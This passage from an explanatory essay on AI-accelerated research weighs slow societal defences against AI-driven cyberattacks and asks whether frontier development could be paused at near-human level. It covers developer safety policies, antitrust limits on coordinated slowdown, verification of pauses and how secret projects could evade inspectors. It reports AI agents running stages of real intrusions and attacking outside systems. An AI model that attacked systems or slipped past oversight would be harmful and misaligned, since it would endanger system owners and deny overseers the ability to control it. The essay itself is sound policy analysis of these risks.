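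The HAWK case went well for defenders because cryptographers learned of the weakness before it could harm any system in use. But replacing encryption that people already rely on means updating browsers, bank systems, identity cards and equipment that may stay in service for decades. NIST published its first lattice standards in August 2024, and its draft plan from later that year would have allowed some of the older methods until 2035. If a better attack broke the lattice standards halfway through the move, organisations would have to start again with different mathematics. Anyone who had recorded their encrypted messages in the meantime could still read them.

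### Defences that AI can't hurry

The delay in replacing encryption is typical of defences that depend on more than research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Most defences need both kinds of work.

| Defence | What AI can speed up | What remains slow |
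|---|---|---|
| Software security | Finding flaws, drafting fixes | Review by maintainers, testing, installation |
| Encryption | Finding attacks, checking proofs | Agreeing on standards, replacing equipment |
| Vaccines | Designing candidates | Clinical trials, factories, distribution |
| Disease detection | Analysing samples | Building laboratories, collecting samples |
| Verifying AI agreements | Designing methods, analysing data | Negotiation, legislation, inspections |

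Faster research may help little if later steps, such as clinical trials, stay slow. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until that December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days, although AI could save more time by improving how trials are run or by preparing designs for whole families of viruses in advance.

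Some people expect to leave such problems to an aligned superintelligence, which could solve them far better than humans can. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some dangers, possibly including new weapons, will arrive before it does, and that some solutions are feasible only in advance. For example, countries are more likely to agree to share power after advanced AI arrives if they make the agreement while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

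Faster change also leaves less time for decisions that people have to make themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had only a day to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start building and testing AI tools for decision-making now, and to remove rules that needlessly hinder officials from using advanced AI. They also propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries to keep power from becoming concentrated.

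An early start helps most with work that AI won't soon speed up. Suppose a defence needs two years of research and then three years of construction, and a year from now AI will make research, but not construction, ten times as fast. Starting the research today instead of next year brings completion forward by only about five weeks, because AI could do that year's research in that time. If the design already exists, starting construction a year earlier brings completion forward by a full year.

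### How long do defenders stay ahead?

Attackers can use the same AI abilities as defenders once those abilities spread. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI still helps defenders more. Both could be right at different times. In the near term, attackers can search decades of existing code for flaws, but in the long run developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release their software.

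Defenders therefore benefit from getting a powerful model first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so December at the earliest. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the best tools.

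In at least one respect, the advantage was shorter than that forecast suggests. By mid-November, about seven months after Glasswing began, Google had found attackers letting AI agents carry out whole stages of real intrusions. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that at least one operation no longer needed a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the patch shows where the problem was. The attackers also may not have had a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Defenders may still be ahead at finding the most difficult flaws, but they can no longer count on much time to install a fix after its release.

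Defenders' advantage on a single flaw may last only days, or never exist. The developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, now release fixes more often because other researchers have independently found flaws that AI had already identified. In November CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. A suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before a fix came out.

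Microsoft and Mozilla fixed many flaws in their own code in seven months, but that was far too little time for open-source maintainers, who fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported. It would barely have been enough time to start switching to new encryption or building a network of vaccine factories. More people to fix flaws would have helped the maintainers more than a slightly longer head start. At 100 fixes a month, three extra months would have added 300 fixes, while doubling the monthly rate would have added 700 over the same seven months.

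Anthropic said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. AI can also do some of the fixing. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, already lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them, though this brings back the risk of outages.

The pace of new models may matter even more. A successor to Mythos Preview could find flaws that Mythos missed, adding to maintainers' backlog before they have cleared it. If developers keep releasing stronger models every few months, slower defenders may never catch up.

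## Could development be held at near-human level, and would one developer's abstention help?

Stopping at near-human AI for a while could give slow defenders and alignment research time to catch up. In the arithmetic at the start, near-human AI made both capabilities and alignment research five times as fast, and alignment still finished a year late. Holding AI at the near-human level for that year, while it keeps working on alignment, would close the gap. Slowing capabilities research to two and a half times its old pace would also close it, because both jobs would then take two years. Without a hold or a slowdown, superintelligence would still arrive before alignment research was finished, and near-human AI would make that happen sooner.

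Pausing for a year at near-human AI would also achieve more than pausing earlier. Today's AI roughly doubles the speed of research, so in a year-long pause now, researchers could do about as much alignment work as they could in two years without AI. With near-human AI, they could do five years' worth. This is the main reason to stop at near-human AI instead of before it, but it matters little if nobody can make development stop there.

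### Ways to hold back

Carlsmith sorts capability restraint by who has to take part. One developer can "burn a lead", slowing down while it stays ahead, or drop out of the race and let others pass it. Collective restraint binds several developers through national law, a treaty, or one country's pressure on another.

| Form | What it needs | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a lead | A clear lead, and a developer willing to give it up | About three months over the nearest American rival |
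| Dropping out | A developer willing to fall behind | The gap to the next developer, or nothing if the two are level |
| National law | A government able to inspect and punish | The country's lead over foreign rivals, perhaps 6 to 12 months for the United States over China |
| International agreement | The United States and China, and control over chips | At least a few years |

The last figure is Carlsmith's estimate, and the others follow from the leads given earlier. He is more optimistic about national law than about international agreements, but still fairly pessimistic overall. Before each risky step, a company would have to convince a neutral regulator that the step was safe, much as aircraft makers do. The regulator would not build AI itself, and companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from each other.

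This arrangement is much harder to set up between rival countries. If an American company had to show an international body how its next system worked, and some of the body's staff might secretly work for China, the US government would assume that the methods had leaked. A hidden Chinese project could then use them. Countries could avoid this problem by banning every further step, with no procedure for approving one. But Carlsmith thinks they would be less willing to sign such a ban, and he doubts they could keep it up for decades. He would prefer a series of safety standards, one for each new level of capability.

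### Anthropic's changing position

In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development on its own if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

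When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) described a problem that would affect any pause tied to a capability level. Its models had come close to some danger thresholds, but its tests couldn't show whether they had crossed them. For example, the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. "Near-human" is at least as vague a threshold, and developers could still be arguing about whether they had reached it when they were well past it.

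The February policy still contains two conditional promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it can too. METR found that AI has nearly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that the company is close to the threshold, though METR used a different baseline. But because rivals are only months behind, the first promise may never apply, and the second depends on every competitor with such a model being careful.

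In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises. That matters for collective restraint because companies will only stop together if they believe each other.

In June, Anthropic said that it expected to join a verified pause, and that stopping alone would mainly change who was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Since June, Anthropic has postponed its next training run without waiting for other developers, which its policy doesn't require. But rivals can't plan around the postponement, because Anthropic is free to end it at any time.

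### Can the companies legally agree to slow down?

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

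On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Within nine hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Competitors who agree to slow product development may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, the Los Angeles Times reports.

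Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. If courts accepted this argument, companies could legally slow down only on their own, which would delay development the least. A law requiring all of them to slow down would avoid the problem, because they wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

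No such law exists yet. At the end of November, Amodei proposed one that would let the government block training or releases, and Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced a voluntary accord but no new laws or real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups can't. Talks between governments are at an even earlier stage. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

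### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Amodei's proposed law would also make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add only 84 days in total, while waiting 90 days would add about a year and a half.

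Even these totals overstate the delay, because a developer can keep using its previous model while it waits. But a waiting period matters more as development speeds up, because it limits how many generations of AI can build on one another in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, far above today's pace, while a 90-day wait allows four. The longer wait would therefore meaningfully slow an intelligence explosion, though each generation could still be much more capable than the last.

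### What would inspectors have to find?

Under an agreement to hold AI at near-human level, a country could cheat by training a stronger model in a known or hidden data centre. It could also use the AI it already has for capabilities research, or improve its algorithms on a small amount of hardware and wait.

Large training runs are the easiest of these to police because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of power. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch machine maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Inspectors could visit data centres, and engineers could design chips that report their location or the kind of work they are doing. Even so, Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos because the hardware has many ordinary uses, and it thinks a country that cheated could inherit the lead. Countries have verified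 treaties on other complex technologies, including nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

A hold that lets alignment work continue is harder to verify than a complete stop. Heavy power use at a data centre that is supposed to be switched off is enough to show a violation. But if the data centre may run 30,000 agents on alignment research, inspectors have to know what the agents are doing, and some results help with both alignment and capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better researcher. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes might be able to tell the difference, because they would have nearly the same access as employees, much like bank supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some, but China and the United States seem unlikely to admit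 each other's evaluators to their laboratories.

Research on algorithms is the hardest to detect, because it can make do with much less hardware. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leading developers stop and a secret project with a fraction $f$ of their computing power continues, it catches up after

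$$t = h \log_2 (1/f),$$

where $h$ is the halving time.

| Halving time | Secret project has 10% of the leaders' computing power | Secret project has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 3.6 months (tenfold progress a year) | 1 year | 2 years |

The last row uses the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier. A pause would probably slow this progress, because fewer people would work on it and they would have fewer chips. But a secret project with near-human AI could go faster than past researchers did. Carlsmith concludes that an agreement focused on chips could hold for at least a few years, and it could set tighter limits on hardware as algorithms improved.

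Inspectors also have less time to find a faster project. If they have a 2% chance of discovering it each month, they have a 42% chance within 27 months but only 22% within 12. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years while it belonged to a treaty banning such weapons, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. Monitoring research closely enough to rule out anything similar would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

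*The Closing Window* (2026) lists algorithmic progress and the spread of hardware among the developments that could make later restraint difficult or impossible. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today. At the 8-month halving rate, it would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four, a number many more groups could obtain. Governments that wait for near-human AI before they start building a verification system may therefore find it much harder to build.

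### If one developer abstains

If a leading developer refuses to build near-human AI but two rivals build it within months, the refusal hardly delays its arrival. The delay could be somewhat longer if the rivals had been copying the leader or racing to catch it. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Zvi argues that Anthropic's participation in the race to superintelligence draws other companies in. But when several companies are close together and one abstains, the others can still copy and chase each other.

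The effect of abstaining on safety depends on who takes the lead and whether other developers also slow down. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer stays in front, 15% if its rival leads, and 5% if everyone slows down. The developer should then abstain only if this has at least a 50% chance of causing the general slowdown. If the risk with the rival in front is 11%, a 17% chance is enough. The argument for carrying on therefore depends heavily on the developer being much safer than the next one. Every developer has an interest in believing this about itself, but it can't be true of most of them.

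Some evidence suggests that companies follow each other's example. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require similar frameworks. Amodei thinks recruitment helps. When people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. But publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product. No leading developer has stopped development, so nobody knows whether the others would follow.

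A developer that dropped out could also change the politics. Sacks could hardly accuse it of seeking rules that protect its own business, and it could spend more of its resources on safety research and publish the results. But it would soon lose its income from leading models and its direct knowledge of what they can do. Some reasons for dropping out don't depend on these effects. As Carlsmith points out, a company might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if it expects somebody else to do it.

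### Before near-human AI, at it, or beyond it?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development before it reaches near-human level, because they don't expect people, or any AI that is safe to use, to solve alignment. They would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks doing this biologically would take more than a decade, since people would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced researchers and then wait for them to do the work. Detailed computer copies of human brains could work faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on this. He also doubts that an international ban would last long enough.

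Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would also stop now, but to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If China proved determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland believes that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, even if AI speeds up safety research.

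Carlsmith comes closest to defending a hold at near-human level. He wants any time gained through restraint to go mainly to safe automated alignment research. Amodei would slow development but not stop it, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A practical objection to any hold is that somebody has to set the limit. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Boaz Barak wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitoring. Barak acknowledges that this requires a cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

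If people could be sure of stopping at near-human AI, stopping there would probably be better than stopping now, because a pause of the same length would produce more alignment research. They can't be sure at present, because no law or agreement would make developers stop there and the system itself would help them move past it. Until governments can enforce a limit, the case for stopping earlier is stronger than it would seem from comparing research output alone.

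### Objections to pausing

A common worry is that progress would build up during a pause, creating what is often called an overhang, and then be released all at once. If the world's chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a two-year pause on training would let developers use nearly 90 times as much effective computing power in their next run. They would skip the models in between and lose the chance to find new faults while those faults were still minor. If the pause also stopped work on algorithms, the jump would be about 11-fold.

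An overhang doesn't make superintelligence arrive sooner than it would have without the pause, and the extra chips could run more alignment researchers in the meantime. The danger comes mainly from how the pause ends. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for moving slowly through the range of capabilities where work on reducing risk does the most good. Governments could do this by raising the limit in small steps, as Carlsmith's gates would. If the agreement collapsed instead, capabilities would jump just when slow progress would help most.

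Carlsmith's greatest concern is that restraint could concentrate power. Governments that don't trust each other might merge their work into one international project, or one country might use AI-powered military dominance to stop everyone else. Whoever controlled the project or the military could become very hard to remove. National regulators need not concentrate power this way, since they can approve AI systems without owning any. Independent oversight bodies and powers that expire would reduce the risk. An unrestrained race could also leave one company or country with too much power.

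The objection about less careful states is strongest against a pause in one country. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead of China, a three-month pause to negotiate would use up a quarter to half of its lead. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argued that a global pause was highly unlikely, so the question is whether a partial one would be worse than none. A short pause with a deadline would limit how much of the lead is lost, and so would Lifland's plan to resume if talks fail. But a treaty that required countries to share their methods could erase the American lead even if nobody cheated.

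Delay does some harm even when everyone takes part. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Bostrom has argued that, counting only people alive today, a delay of a few years at most is justified even if the initial risk is 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith thinks a delay of a few years would easily pass the test and a longer one might. Near-human AI strengthens the case for those first years, since it could speed up alignment research and save lives through medicine in the meantime.

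### Does near-human AI make a pause easier?

Near-human AI could help hold development at that level by providing evidence of danger. Companies that had long said they couldn't slow down began to do so in 2026, after AI agents attacked outside systems and AI visibly sped up its own development. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Near-human AI could also help inspectors by searching satellite images, customs records and computer logs for hidden projects, or by checking a rival's safety evidence without revealing the rival's secrets. People would have to trust the AI that did this, and a country would be unlikely to trust its rival's AI.

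But a near-human system that behaved well would give people much less reason for alarm. If years passed without a serious incident, voters and investors could reasonably ask why developers should stop, even though good behaviour at one level of capability doesn't guarantee it at the next.

Developers have financial reasons both to oppose a hold and to accept one. A company that has just raised $81 billion from investors is under pressure to grow, and better models are the obvious way to do it. But a hold would let developers keep selling their existing systems and save the cost of training new ones, as long as their rivals stopped too. A developer that was behind would object most, because the agreement would keep it behind.

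A hold would let hospitals, banks and software companies keep using the near-human AI they had, so their dependence on it would be less of an obstacle than it first appears. But that dependence would make it much harder to give up near-human AI if researchers discovered during the hold that it was misaligned. Governments would then have to switch off a system that much of the economy, the alignment research and the inspections relied on.
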